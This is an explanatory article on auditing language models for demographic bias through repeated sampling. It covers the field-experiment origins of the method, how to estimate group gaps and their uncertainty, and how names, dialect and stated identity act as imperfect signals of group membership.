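# Auditing language models for bias by repeated sampling: conditions, controls and the estimation of group differences

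## How repeated-sampling bias audits work and where they came from

A repeated-sampling bias audit is an experiment that tests whether a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, treats people differently according to the group they appear to belong to. The auditor writes a request, for instance to decide whether a job applicant should get an interview, and prepares versions of it that differ only in a detail such as the applicant's name. The auditor sends each version to the model many times and compares the answers for one group of names with the answers for another. Researchers have audited models this way on hiring, haggling over used cars and classifying emergency calls to the police. The design comes from labour economics, where researchers sent made-up résumés to real employers and counted the replies.

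### Why one answer reveals little

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe a language model as a system that takes in some text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. In their example, the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and a few other words less. The software then samples one word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next word. A second run from the same starting text can therefore pick different words and end in a different answer.

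Suppose a prompt contains a résumé and asks for a yes or a no on an interview. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, each answer is like the toss of a weighted coin. If that probability is the same for both names, an auditor who asks once about Emily and once about Lakisha will get different answers by chance 48% of the time. If the probabilities are instead 0.7 for Emily and 0.5 for Lakisha, which is a serious gap, the two answers will still agree half the time.

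The auditor therefore has to compare distributions of answers, meaning how often the model says yes for each name or, where the answer is a number, how often it gives each number. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, points out that a tester can sometimes read the probability of an answer directly from the model instead of sampling. This doesn't work when the provider hides the probabilities or the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the auditor then has to estimate the distribution by asking the same question many times.

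In these audits, the base case is the résumé, patient description or request whose content stays fixed. The signal is the wording that indicates which group a person belongs to, such as a name or a stated identity. A condition is one level of the factor under study, such as "Black-associated name" or "no name". Many audits vary several factors at once, and each combination of levels is a cell (for example, Black-associated name, female, rating task). A draw is one response to one exact prompt.

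### The field experiments

Changing the name and keeping everything else the same is a much older method than language models. Social scientists and government agencies have run such tests on people for at least fifty years. Some early tests sent pairs of actors, one white and one Black or Hispanic, to apply for the same job in person. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, list several problems with this method. No two actors match in every respect an employer might care about. The actors also knew the purpose of the study and could unintentionally change their behaviour in interviews. Actors were so expensive that samples stayed small, and one badly matched pair could largely determine the result.

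Paper résumés avoid most of these problems. Bertrand and Mullainathan took real résumés from two job-search websites, removed the names and contact details, and swapped schools and employers so that résumés from Boston could be sent out in Chicago and vice versa. They chose the first names whose frequency differed most by race in Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979, then asked 30 people in Chicago about each name. Maurice and Jerome failed this check because many respondents did not think of them as distinctively Black, although they were in the birth records. Between July 2001 and May 2002, the researchers sent 4,870 résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements. They sent four to most advertisements, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly gave one résumé in each pair a Black-associated name.

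Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-associated names and 6.45% of those with Black-associated names. The gap of 3.20 percentage points was about as large as the effect of eight more years of experience. Differences in qualifications cannot explain the gap, because the names were assigned to the résumés at random.

If the researchers had sent out another 4,870 résumés, they would not have found a gap of exactly 3.20 points again. The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically move from one repetition to the next. For a share p among n independent answers, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 2,435 résumés in each group, this gives 0.60 points for the white-associated names and 0.50 for the Black-associated ones. The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 0.78 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on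 either side of the estimate, here from about 1.7 to 4.7 points. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true gap.

The American Statistical Association defines a p-value in *The ASA Statement on p-Values* (2016) as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The model here is that names make no difference and each callback is independent of the others. Under that model, a gap at least this large would occur about 4 times in 100,000. A p-value does not measure the probability that a hypothesis is true, according to the Association's six principles, which Retraction Watch reprinted in *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016). The result therefore does not mean there is a 4-in-100,000 chance that employers are unbiased,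 though people often read it that way. The Association also warns against basing a policy decision only on whether a p-value passes a threshold.

The weakest part of the calculation is its assumption that the résumés are independent. Résumés sent to the same employer are all subject to that employer's habits, and résumés with the same first name, such as Aisha, all carry whatever that name suggests. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that their result stayed significant when they allowed for links within an employer or within a first name. Among the Black women's names, callback rates ran from 2.2% for Aisha to 9.6% for Ebony, which was higher than the 7.9% for Emily, one of the white women's names. Chance could produce much of the spread between names, because each female name appeared on only about 200 résumés and each male name on about 70. The researchers could rule out chance as the full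 explanation in only one of the four race-and-sex groups, the Black women's names.

Eighteen years later, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) ran the experiment on a much larger scale in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. This time the aim was to find out which companies discriminate, so they applied to the same ones repeatedly. They picked 108 very large American firms and aimed for 125 entry-level vacancies at each, every one in a different county. Each vacancy received up to eight applications, sent in pairs with one distinctively white name and one distinctively Black name. In total, they sent 83,643 applications for 11,114 jobs. They also used far more names, about 500 full names for each combination of race and sex, so that no single name could affect the overall result much.

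Firms contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names within 30 days and 23.0% of those with Black names. The gap was also 2.1 points after the researchers adjusted for the other details they had varied. This average does not show how much firms differed. The racial gap had a standard deviation of 1.9 points across companies, and the fifth of firms with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. For sex, the average gap was close to zero, but the standard deviation across firms was 2.7 points because some firms favoured men and others favoured women.

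### From employers to language models

When companies began to build language models into their products, researchers used the same method. Julian Nyarko, a law professor at Stanford, explained why in an interview with the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), *Why Large Language Models Like ChatGPT Treat Black- and White-Sounding Names Differently* (2024). Companies keep the workings and training data of the best-known models private, so outsiders can't inspect them for bias directly, much as they can't read the mind of an employer they suspect of prejudice. But they can change one detail in a prompt and see whether the response changes.

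In *What's in a Name?*, first circulated in 2024, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 for advice about a named person in five scenarios: what to offer a seller for a bicycle, car or house; who would win a chess match; how a candidate would fare in an election; how high a team would draft an athlete; and what starting salary to offer a new employee. Variations on these scenarios, with three levels of background detail, made 42 prompt templates. The researchers filled each template with 40 names, taken from survey research on which names Americans associate with which race, and ran each combination 100 times, for a total of 168,000 responses. They say they repeated each prompt because the model's output is random, and chose 100 runs as a compromise between statistical power and cost.

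In most scenarios the advice was less favourable for names associated with Black people and with women, and least favourable for names associated with Black women. In an example Nyarko gave in the Stanford HAI interview, the model suggested offering about $150 for a used bicycle when the seller had a white-sounding name and $75 when the seller had a Black-sounding name. In the basketball scenario, the advice favoured Black athletes. The differences mostly disappeared when the prompt included a number to base the answer on, such as the bicycle's list value. The models tested are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the study's design remains more useful.

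An auditor can give a model the same résumé under the same name a hundred times, each time in a fresh conversation with no trace of the earlier ones. No employer would put up with this. Kline and colleagues left a day or two between pairs of applications so that firms would not notice the experiment, and Bertrand and Mullainathan never sent the same name twice to one advertisement. But all hundred of the model's answers come from a single decision-maker. Bertrand and Mullainathan's 4,870 résumés went to more than a thousand different advertisements, so their average describes a labour market. The same number of answers from one model describes only that model, just as the results for one of Kline and colleagues' 108 firms describe only that firm.

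Later audits have allocated their samples in different ways. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, prioritized realistic base cases. They took 801 real applications to teach in a Texas school district, with interview transcripts, and made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four racial groups and two sexes. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) used only 15 pairs of scenarios but ran each version 30 times on each of eleven models in two languages, for 19,800 classifications. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses roughly 2 billion data points. At that size almost any difference looks statistically significant, so the study averages the scores for each entity (the person, group or thing under test) before running any tests.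 The strength of the evidence then depends on the number of entities, however many responses were collected for each one.

### Four thousand answers

In an invented example, a company uses a language model to screen job applicants, and an auditor wants to know whether it favours one of two groups, A or B. She takes 20 résumés and chooses five names that people associate with each group. She puts each of the ten names on each résumé, which gives 200 prompts, and sends every prompt to the model 20 times. This produces 4,000 yes-or-no answers, 2,000 for each group. The model advances applicants with group A names 1,040 times (52%) and applicants with group B names 960 times (48%).

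Is the model biased against group B? The two percentages leave that open, because several quite different states of affairs would produce them.

The most obvious source of variation is the random sampling of answers. Another 4,000 answers from the same 200 prompts would give slightly different totals, and the auditor needs to know how different. This is the only source of variation that reliably shrinks with more repetition.

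The résumés are a sample too. If the model treated 19 of them identically under both sets of names, and advanced the twentieth 90% of the time for group A and 10% for group B, the overall gap would still be 4 points. With another 20 résumés, the gap might vanish or double. Miller distinguishes between uncertainty from the choice of questions, here the résumés, and uncertainty from randomness in the answers. Asking each question more times reduces only the second.

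Names can distort the result in the same way, and the sample of names is even smaller, at five per group. If four of the group A names scored 48%, the same as the group B names, and the fifth scored 68%, the group A average would be 52%. The auditor would have learned something about one name, perhaps that it belongs to a celebrity or suggests a wealthy family, but very little about group A.

She also used a single wording. "Should we interview this person?" and "Does this person meet the bar for an interview?" ask for nearly the same judgement, but the model may answer them differently, and the gap between groups may change too. *BiAxisBias* (2026) tests for this by asking models five equivalent versions of a question and comparing the changes in their answers with those seen when the same prompt is repeated. Layout can matter as much as phrasing. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit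 Decides the Verdict*, found that models comparing candidates side by side favoured whoever was listed first, and that this effect was as large as any demographic effect in their data.

The last source is the model. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave fourteen models the same prompt and the same pairs of applicants. The gaps ranged from 2.12 points in favour of white-associated names, in a model from 2023, to 3.01 points in favour of Black-associated names, in a model from 2024. The auditor in the example tested only one model, so if the company moves to a newer version, the size and direction of her 4-point gap may not carry over.

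## What a measured group difference can and cannot mean

Suppose the auditor in that example adds résumés, names and wordings until she is sure that this model advances résumés with group A names 4 percentage points more often than those with group B names. This difference doesn't measure how the model treats any one applicant, or how many people in group B will lose an interview if a company uses it, though readers tend to interpret it in these ways. To make either claim, she has to measure something else.

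### Four quantities

Let pᵢ(A) be the probability that the model advances base case i when the résumé carries a group A signal, and pᵢ(B) the same for group B. The gap on a single base case is

dᵢ = pᵢ(A) − pᵢ(B)

Most audits report the average signed gap over all n base cases, usually called the group gap:

D = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

Gao and colleagues, for example, subtract the callback rate for Black-associated names from the rate for white-associated names, over 24,024 pairs of résumés per model. The average absolute gap ignores the direction of each difference:

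M = (|d₁| + |d₂| + … + |dₙ|) / n

The real-world disparity compares actual people who go through a system in use:

R = share of real group A applicants selected − share of real group B applicants selected

The table gives figures for an invented model that screens applicants for one job.

| Résumé | Advanced with group A name | Advanced with group B name | Gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced applicant | 70% | 50% | +20 points |
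| Recent graduate | 40% | 60% | −20 points |
| Average signed gap | 55% | 55% | 0 points |
| Average absolute gap | | | 20 points |

If changing the name on a résumé raised half the applicants' chances by 20 points and lowered the other half's by 20 points, the average signed gap would be zero, and an auditor who reported only that figure would find no bias. The average absolute gap would reveal these changes, but not who was disadvantaged. Random sampling also inflates the absolute gap, because chance differences in opposite directions no longer cancel. If a model advanced every applicant half the time, regardless of group, an auditor who took 20 draws per résumé and group would still find an average absolute gap of about 13 points.

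In the standard notation, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) set out in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, the effect on one individual is the difference between two outcomes, one for each version of the treatment. When a person makes the decision, only one of those outcomes ever happens. An employer who has read a résumé as Emily's can't read it afresh as Lakisha's, so field researchers have to estimate averages instead. A language model can read the same résumé afresh under each name, so with enough draws an auditor can estimate the gap for each résumé separately.

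Suppose a company uses the model in the table, and every real applicant's résumé resembles one of the two tested. In group A, 80% are experienced and 20% are recent graduates, while group B has the opposite mix. The model advances 64% of group A (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40%) and 58% of group B (0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 60%), a disparity of 6 points in favour of group A. If the two groups exchanged mixes, the disparity would be 6 points in favour of group B, but the audit results would be the same.

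The company might respond by deleting the names. If the model then advances 60% of experienced applicants and 50% of graduates in both groups, the gap on every résumé is zero, and so are both averages. Group A's overall rate is still 6 points higher (58% against 52%) because more of its applicants are experienced. Whether that is unfair depends on how much experience matters for the job, which swapping names doesn't measure.

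### Real applicants differ in more than their names

Gaebler and colleagues measured both a name gap and a real-world disparity using 801 applications to a Texas school district. Of the applicants, 67% were women; 45% were Black, 39% white and 10% Hispanic.

The researchers removed each applicant's name, college, title and pronouns, along with other clues such as a mention of a husband. They filled the gaps to match each of the eight combinations of race and sex, using 20 full names per combination. Regardless of group, they picked the college at random from three similar Texas universities. They gave each model the job description, résumé and interview transcript, and had it write a summary of the candidate and give a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5. As a check, they asked the models to name the race and sex of these synthetic applicants, and in most cases the answers matched the intended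 group more than 90% of the time.

The eight models, all from 2024 or earlier, rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than white ones. On GPT-3.5, the pattern held across four rewordings of the prompt. It also held when the researchers removed the interviews, told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidance, or changed the location to a mostly white district in West Virginia. The *Supplemental Material* to the published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), covers eleven models and converts the ratings into hiring decisions, where the gaps are a few percentage points. The paper suggests that developers' efforts to correct bias after the initial training may have caused the differences, but it does not test this.

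The group differences were less consistent in the unaltered applications. If the district had hired only applicants whom GPT-3.5 rated 5, it would have selected women more often than men, and Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. If it had hired everyone rated 4 or above, it would have selected white applicants more often, and with a cut-off of 3 it would have selected the groups at nearly equal rates. These estimates are imprecise, and even with more data they would not show whether the model was biased, because the applicants in one group may have been better qualified.

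Gaebler and colleagues call their own name-swapping method a conservative measure of unequal impact. They give the example of a system that deletes names and pronouns before it rates anyone. An auditor who swapped names would correctly conclude that the names had no effect, but other details in the file could still reveal a person's group and lower the rating. When the researchers deleted the obvious markers of race and sex from the applications in their study, the disparities among real applicants hardly changed. A simple statistical model could still predict race and sex from the remaining text and, according to the supplement, did so about as well as from the full text.

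They also warn that the result may not hold for other tasks or other applicants, and cite studies that found gaps in the opposite direction, including the one by Salinas and colleagues. The two studies are compatible because one concerns ratings of long, detailed applications for a teaching job, while the other mostly concerns quick advice on prices, salaries and contests. Neither supports a general claim that language models favour or disfavour Black people.

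A company's own procedures also affect who is hired. It may reject half the applicants with a keyword filter before the model sees them, delete names, or average the model's score with a recruiter's. The cut-off matters too, because a small difference in ratings affects only people close to it. In the supplement, the largest gaps in hiring rates occurred at the highest cut-offs. Salinas and colleagues therefore recommend auditing a model at the point where an organisation deploys it.

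### Can race change while everything else stays the same?

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) notes that social scientists widely regard audit studies as the gold standard for detecting discrimination. The usual explanation is that the experiment changes race and holds everything else fixed, but several scholars say this is impossible even in principle.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, treats racial categories as products of history, such as slavery and segregation, with no basis in biology. On this view, a person's race affects what other facts about them mean. Her example is a high school diploma listed on the résumés of a Black applicant and a white applicant. Segregation and neglect left many American cities with large differences in average quality between schools in Black and white neighbourhoods, so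 an employer may interpret the same diploma differently depending on the applicant's race. The researcher could name a particular school, but employers may then make other assumptions about a Black graduate of a mostly white school. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that audit studies do not measure the effect of race alone "because there is no such thing to measure".

Rose (2022), an economist, agrees in *A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research* that no experiment could isolate race, and adds that details meant to rule out other explanations can also weaken the racial contrast. For example, a researcher who worries that a name also suggests poverty or poor schooling may give both applicants the same impressive degree. But if Emily and Latisha both graduated with top honours in mathematics from Harvard, an employer may see less of a social difference between them than their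 names alone would suggest.

Sen and Wasow (2016) accept much of this criticism but argue that the experiments can still be informative. In *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, they propose treating race as a collection of elements, some of which an experiment can change. Researchers can then measure the effect of exposing someone to one racial cue without claiming to have changed race as a whole.

The philosopher Naftali Weinberger thinks this still does not explain why researchers choose the names they do. In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (2023), he argues that audits change a signal for race, not race itself. He compares an audit to a test of whether buyers pay more for authentic paintings. A dealer cannot turn a forgery into an original, but can list an original as a forgery and see what people offer. The test works because such labels are usually accurate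 outside the experiment. In the same way, a researcher replaces a name with one the applicant would plausibly have had if they belonged to the other group.

Kohler-Hausmann and Weinberger disagree less than they first appear to. Kohler-Hausmann thinks audits can provide evidence of discrimination because most people already agree that applicants with the listed credentials deserve equal treatment, whatever their race. Weinberger accepts that sociological and moral judgements help determine what counts as a signal for race. His reply succeeds if the claim is only that changing the name changed the outcome. It also suits language models, because the auditor doesn't have to establish when, or whether, a model forms anything like a perception of race.

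Showing that these names lowered the score does not by itself show that being Black lowered it. That inference also requires what Butler and Homola, in *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names*, call the excludability assumption, which is that people respond only to the race a name suggests and to nothing else about the name. They tested this assumption for human subjects using many names and public records. Auditors cannot assume it holds for a language model, which may have learned quite different associations from its training text.

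### Every edit is a compound treatment

An auditor who wants a model to treat a patient as a woman can write "patient gender: female", change the pronouns, or change "Mr" to "Ms". Yang, Levy and colleagues point out in *Compared to What?* (2026) that each of these edits also changes incidental features of the text, such as its length and how common its words are. They therefore describe every edit as a compound treatment, which combines the attribute under study with the words that convey it.

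Statisticians say that treatment variation irrelevance holds when every version of a treatment has the same effect. Suppose a trial reports that exercise lowers blood pressure, but some participants swam and others lifted weights. "The effect of exercise" has a single value only if both activities have the same effect; otherwise, it depends on which exercise, or what mix, is meant. Likewise, "the effect of being female" on a model's diagnosis has no single value if pronouns and explicit labels produce different gaps, as different signals often do.

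Yang and colleagues list three established ways to deal with this, each leading to a different claim. The auditor can define the treatment so narrowly that only one version exists, and report the effect of replacing "Emily" with "Lakisha" in one particular line. That claim is safe, but it interests few people. She can instead use many versions and show that the gap stays about the same in all of them, which best supports a claim about the group. Or she can accept that the versions differ and state the conditions under which an average over them is meaningful. Yang and colleagues use a form of this third approach, comparing the effect of an edit with that of harmless rewording. In one test, swapping a patient's gender changed a model's answers barely more often than rephrasing a sentence did.

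*Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) made twelve versions of each résumé and signalled race partly through a clause about the applicant's affiliations and languages. This is a compound treatment, because the clause conveys more than race. The measured race differences are small and vary in direction between models, and no later analysis can separate them from the effects of the clause's other content. A model might, for instance, score applicants higher for a second language and so appear to favour the group whose résumés mention one. White and Native American applicants ranked last, but this may reflect a weak signal of race, since models often failed to identify those two groups.

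Gaebler and colleagues had stronger evidence because they used 20 names for each group. When they reanalysed their data to allow for the effect of individual names, the gaps between groups hardly changed. A few unusual names are therefore unlikely to have caused the result, but something that all 20 names in a group share, such as a suggestion of social class, could still have caused it.

### Differences that may be proper

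Even a perfectly measured effect of group membership is not always a fault. A doctor who sees a 30-year-old woman with pain in the lower abdomen should consider a pregnancy test, and a model would be worse if it gave the same advice for a man. Yang and colleagues say that their method measures sensitivity to an attribute, not whether that sensitivity is appropriate. Much of their medical evidence comes from a benchmark that leaves out questions about sex-specific conditions such as ovarian and prostate cancer, so gender should make no difference to the remaining answers. They also hold that race should make no difference to the prescription of pain medication.

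Outside medicine, people often agree on the size of an effect and disagree about whether it is wrong. Kohler-Hausmann gives an example from the lawsuit over Harvard admissions. The plaintiffs' expert calculated that a certain kind of Asian-American applicant with a 25% chance of admission would have had more than a 36% chance if white and more than a 95% chance if African-American. She points out that someone can accept these figures and still ask whether the policy was discriminatory. More admissions data cannot answer that question, because the answer depends on what a university owes its applicants.

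An auditor therefore needs to write down which differences count as failures before she sees the results. Suppose a model recommends heart tests more often for men with chest pain than for women. A defender of the model could say that heart disease is more common in men than in women of the same age. If the model had recommended more tests for women, the same person could have said that doctors often miss heart disease in women. If either result can be explained away, the model can't fail the audit. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make a related criticism of research on race. They find that scholars often count an effect as racial only if they already consider it wrongful, without stating the moral theory behind that choice.

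A usable rule specifies the cases and outcomes it covers. For a set of medical prompts, it might allow the recommended tests for abdominal pain to differ by sex but not by race, and allow neither to affect whether a patient with a broken arm gets a painkiller. The auditor then calculates the gap separately for cases where the rule allows a difference and cases where it does not, because in a pooled estimate a justified difference can hide or exaggerate an unjustified one.

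### Averaged over which prompts?

Any average gives each prompt a weight, even if nobody chose the weights deliberately. In general form, the group gap is

D = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

where the weights w add up to 1. A plain average gives every base case the weight 1/n. For the model in the table, this produces a gap of zero. If three quarters of a company's applications come from experienced people, weights that reflect this give a gap of 10 points in favour of group A (0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 20).

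Field experiments with human employers show that this is a practical problem. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) reviews studies from Australia and Sweden in which women received more callbacks than men in occupations where most workers were women. In the Swedish study, the advantage was concentrated in those occupations. An average for "women" across all jobs would therefore depend heavily on how many nursing and truck-driving posts the researchers included. The same issue affects the results of Salinas and colleagues, where the gap in the basketball scenario ran in the opposite direction to most of the others. Adding more sports scenarios would have moved an overall average towards zero even with no change in the models.

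The choice of names works in the same way. Gaebler and colleagues trained a statistical model on voter records to predict race and sex from names, then used the 20 names per group with the highest predicted probabilities. Such names signal race and sex clearly, which makes an effect easier to detect. But many people in each group have less distinctive names, and the average effect for them may well be smaller.

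The auditor has to name the population of prompts that her average describes, such as applications to one employer in the past year, so that other people can interpret it. She then has to draw or weight her base cases to match that population. If she doesn't know how people will use the model, she can weight every type of task equally and publish the gap for each type, so that readers can apply their own weights. Either way, she has to decide in advance, because someone who picked the weights after seeing the results could report any gap from 20 points in favour of group A to 20 points in favour of group B for the model in the table.

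## Signalling a group: names, dialect and explicit labels

A language model receives only text, so an auditor has to express a person's group in words. Researchers mostly do this with a name, a dialect, a record of earlier conversations or a plain statement of identity. Experiments from 2026 found that one of these signals can produce a gap in favour of Black users while another produces a gap against them. This makes it unsafe to use just one signal and describe the result as the model's treatment of the group, as many researchers do.

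### Four ways to ask one question

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) used all four signals in requests for medical, salary and legal advice. In one request, a user reports two days of unexplained weight loss and asks whether to see a doctor. The table shows how the researchers signalled that this user is Black.

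| Signal | Example | What else it brings |
|---|---|---|
| Name | A note before the question: "User name is Tyrone" | Social class, age, how common the name is |
| Dialect | "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days" | Informality, region, different grammar |
| Dialogue history | An earlier chat about converting a 2011 Cadillac Escalade to electric power | Topic, writing style, a much longer prompt |
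| Stated identity | A note before the question: "User is a Black male" | A hint that race matters to the request |

The notes imitate a chatbot's memory of facts about its user. Dialect changes the wording of the question, which the notes leave as it is. The dialect here is African American English (AAE), which has its own grammatical rules. For example, "he be walking to school" describes a habit. Many Black Americans don't speak AAE, and some of its speakers aren't Black. AAE also has no obvious white counterpart. Tonneau and colleagues compared it with standard English, which doesn't mark a user as white the way a name like Emily does.

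The dialogue histories came from real conversations by people who had given their race and gender. In one of the two collections, the researchers could match conversations that began with the same message. In the other, they matched only the structure, so one user might have asked about credit card debt and another about cats, and a difference in advice could come from the topic rather than the user's race or gender.

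Stated identity is the cleanest of the four signals because it adds only a few words to the prompt, but people seldom state their race before asking about a symptom. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, suggest that a model may treat such a statement as a request for a tailored answer, even when it is irrelevant to the question. All four signals are therefore compound treatments. Each changes something in the prompt besides group membership, and the more natural signals tend to change more.

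### How far the signals agree

Tonneau and colleagues began with 501 requests for which race and gender should make no difference. They expanded these to 14,440 by varying details such as the city, then combined them with the signals to make 14.8 million prompts. They tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The models had to answer with a yes, a no or a salary.

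For each request, they subtracted the average answer without any signal from the average answer with a given signal. This gave each signal a list of shifts, one per request, and they then correlated the lists. A correlation of 1 means that two signals raise and lower the answers to the same requests in the same proportions, and 0 means that their shifts have no linear relationship.

| Comparison | Average correlation |
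|---|---|
| Same group, names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Same group, dialogue histories from different collections | 0.92 |
| Same group, names and stated identity | 0.84 |
| Same group, dialogue history and other signals | 0.70 |
| Same group, dialect and other signals | 0.49 |
| Same group, different kinds of signal overall | 0.66 |
| Black and white, same kind of signal | 0.98 |

The correlation of 0.99 between name lists does not prove that names measure race consistently, because Black-associated and white-associated names also had a correlation of about 0.99. Most of the shift must therefore come from something both sets of prompts share, perhaps just a note with a name in it. Dialect may likewise differ from the other signals partly because it is the only one that involves rewriting the question.

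Tonneau and colleagues concluded from the last two rows that the choice of signal affects a model's answers more than the choice of group. This is right about the pattern of answers across requests, but it doesn't rule out a gap between groups, because constant differences don't affect a correlation. If a model recommended a salary exactly $5,000 lower for every Black user, the correlation between the groups would still be 1.

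The researchers therefore also divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for white users, separately for each signal. Names and dialogue histories mostly gave ratios close to 1, while dialect and stated identity often did not. In eight of the nine combinations of task and model, at least two signals gave racial gaps in opposite directions, with 95% confidence intervals that did not overlap, and the same was true of gender. On legal questions, for example, GPT-5.2 gave Black users more favourable answers than white users under some signals and less favourable ones under others.

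Some of these reversals may be small in practice. Each ratio uses up to a million prompts, so the intervals can be narrow enough to separate a slight advantage from a slight disadvantage. The signals also changed the answers a great deal for everyone. In a smaller check, GPT-5.2 advised between 72% and 92% of users to seek care, depending on the signal, and its average recommended salary ranged from about $81,700 to $93,600. The averages changed far less when the researchers reran the same prompts.

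Tonneau and colleagues also estimate how often an audit with a single signal would mislead. They used the direction of bias found with most signals as the reference, and a single signal gave the opposite direction in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. The majority result isn't necessarily correct, though. If names barely convey race to a model and dialect conveys it strongly, dialect may be the more informative signal even when its result differs from the majority.

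Weeber and colleagues reached a similar result with more than ten million responses from seven models, only one of which Tonneau and colleagues had also tested. They made 24 comparisons for each signal, looking for differences by age, gender or race on eight tasks. When users stated their identity in their own message, 20 of the 24 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. Only one did when a name appeared in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message), and nine did when the signal was a conversation history written by a real person. On two tasks, the order of Black and white users reversed between stated identities and conversation histories.

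### What a name brings with it

Hiring experiments have long used names to signal a group, and most real applications include them. But *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) observes that a name "rarely points to one clean attribute".

Social class is the best-known complication. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their design cannot separate it from race. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) shows how to separate it from gender. To test gender alone, it uses first names with no strong class association, such as Carla and Rodrigo. To test both, it uses names that suggest low or high status, such as Nayareth and Agustina for women and Byron and Agustín for men, so that each gender appears with each class. An auditor could build a similar set for race. She should still measure the model's decisions, because a model can link a surname to an elite university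 without favouring people with that surname.

Names can also suggest age or foreignness, which is easy to overlook, even in published lists. Tonneau and colleagues took the 50 names most strongly associated with each combination of race and gender from each of three lists. For Black women, the names from Tzioumis (2018) included Hattie, Mamie and Bessie, which suggest someone several generations older than Jamyah and Kaniya, from the list by Rosenman and colleagues (2023). For white men, the Rosenman list included Colt and Brody but also Yitzchok, Patryk and Vasilios, which suggest Jewish, Polish and Greek families. Choosing the names most strongly associated with a race favours names like these, because nearly everyone called Yitzchok is white. An audit that used them might partly measure how a model treats religious minorities or immigrants.

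Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, tested the influence of age and popularity directly. They gave five small open models a sentence with a blank, such as one about a person filling out a tax return, and asked which of two names fitted the blank better. The names came from the 500 most popular of the 1980s and the 2010s. Across 300,000 responses, the order of the two names had the largest effect, followed by gender, age, popularity and race. Most of the models preferred older and more popular names. The ranking may not carry over to hiring, because choosing a name for a blank is very different from choosing an employee and some of the sentences were about age. But an auditor who compares common white-associated names with rare Black-associated ones can't assume that any gap is due to race.

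Rare names also reach a model in a different form from common ones. A program called a tokenizer first splits text into pieces, or tokens, from a fixed vocabulary. Common words are usually single tokens, while rarer words are split into several. *Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023) examined 5,748 American first names and found that white-associated and male names were more likely than others to be single tokens. Apparent racial bias might therefore be a response to split names rather than to race.

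To find out, they put 686 names that varied in race, gender and number of tokens into multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations. For each name, they recorded how often BERT chose a wrong answer when that answer contained a given word, such as "violent". These rates formed the name's profile. If names made no difference, a simple classifier would sort the profiles of two groups correctly about half the time. It was right almost every time when it compared Black and white women's names that were all single tokens, so race mattered even with tokenization held constant. It also usually separated single-token names from names split into several tokens within the same race and gender. Results for two other models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, were similar but weaker.

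The imbalance found in BERT, which dates from 2018, persists in newer models. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, ran nearly half a million first names from Florida voter records through the tokenizers of 12 modern models. Among 7,469 fairly common names, 47% of white-associated names were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 18% of Black-associated names. The figures were 65% for white men's names and 12% for Black women's. After the researchers adjusted for frequency and length, the odds of being a single token were still 58% lower for Black-associated names than for white-associated ones.

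They then matched 200 single-token names with 200 fragmented ones of the same race and gender and similar frequency and length. They read off the probabilities of adjectives relevant to a decision, such as "promising" for a fellowship, partway through the computation of three models. On average, single-token names shifted these probabilities by two to three percentage points towards competence, promise and trustworthiness. In a medical scenario, the shift was towards words like "worried", so the effect is not simply to favour the person. The effect was strong in Qwen and inconsistent in Ministral. By the end of the computation, it had shrunk for fellowships and reversed for hiring and medical concern. This is good evidence that models process fragmented names differently, but weaker evidence that this will bias an audit's final answers. The names may also have differed in how often they appeared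 in the training text, which the researchers could not observe.

Bhetwal and colleagues found no large effect of token count on which names the models chose. However, they looked only at averages, and most of their names were popular, which limited how much tokenization could vary.

### Choosing names and checking that they work

An auditor can start from an existing list of names. Elder and Hayes's (2023) list draws on people's perceptions of names, while the Rosenman list comes from voter files. Perceptions and records can disagree, as Bertrand and Mullainathan found with Maurice and Jerome, so a name is safer to use if both link it to the intended group.

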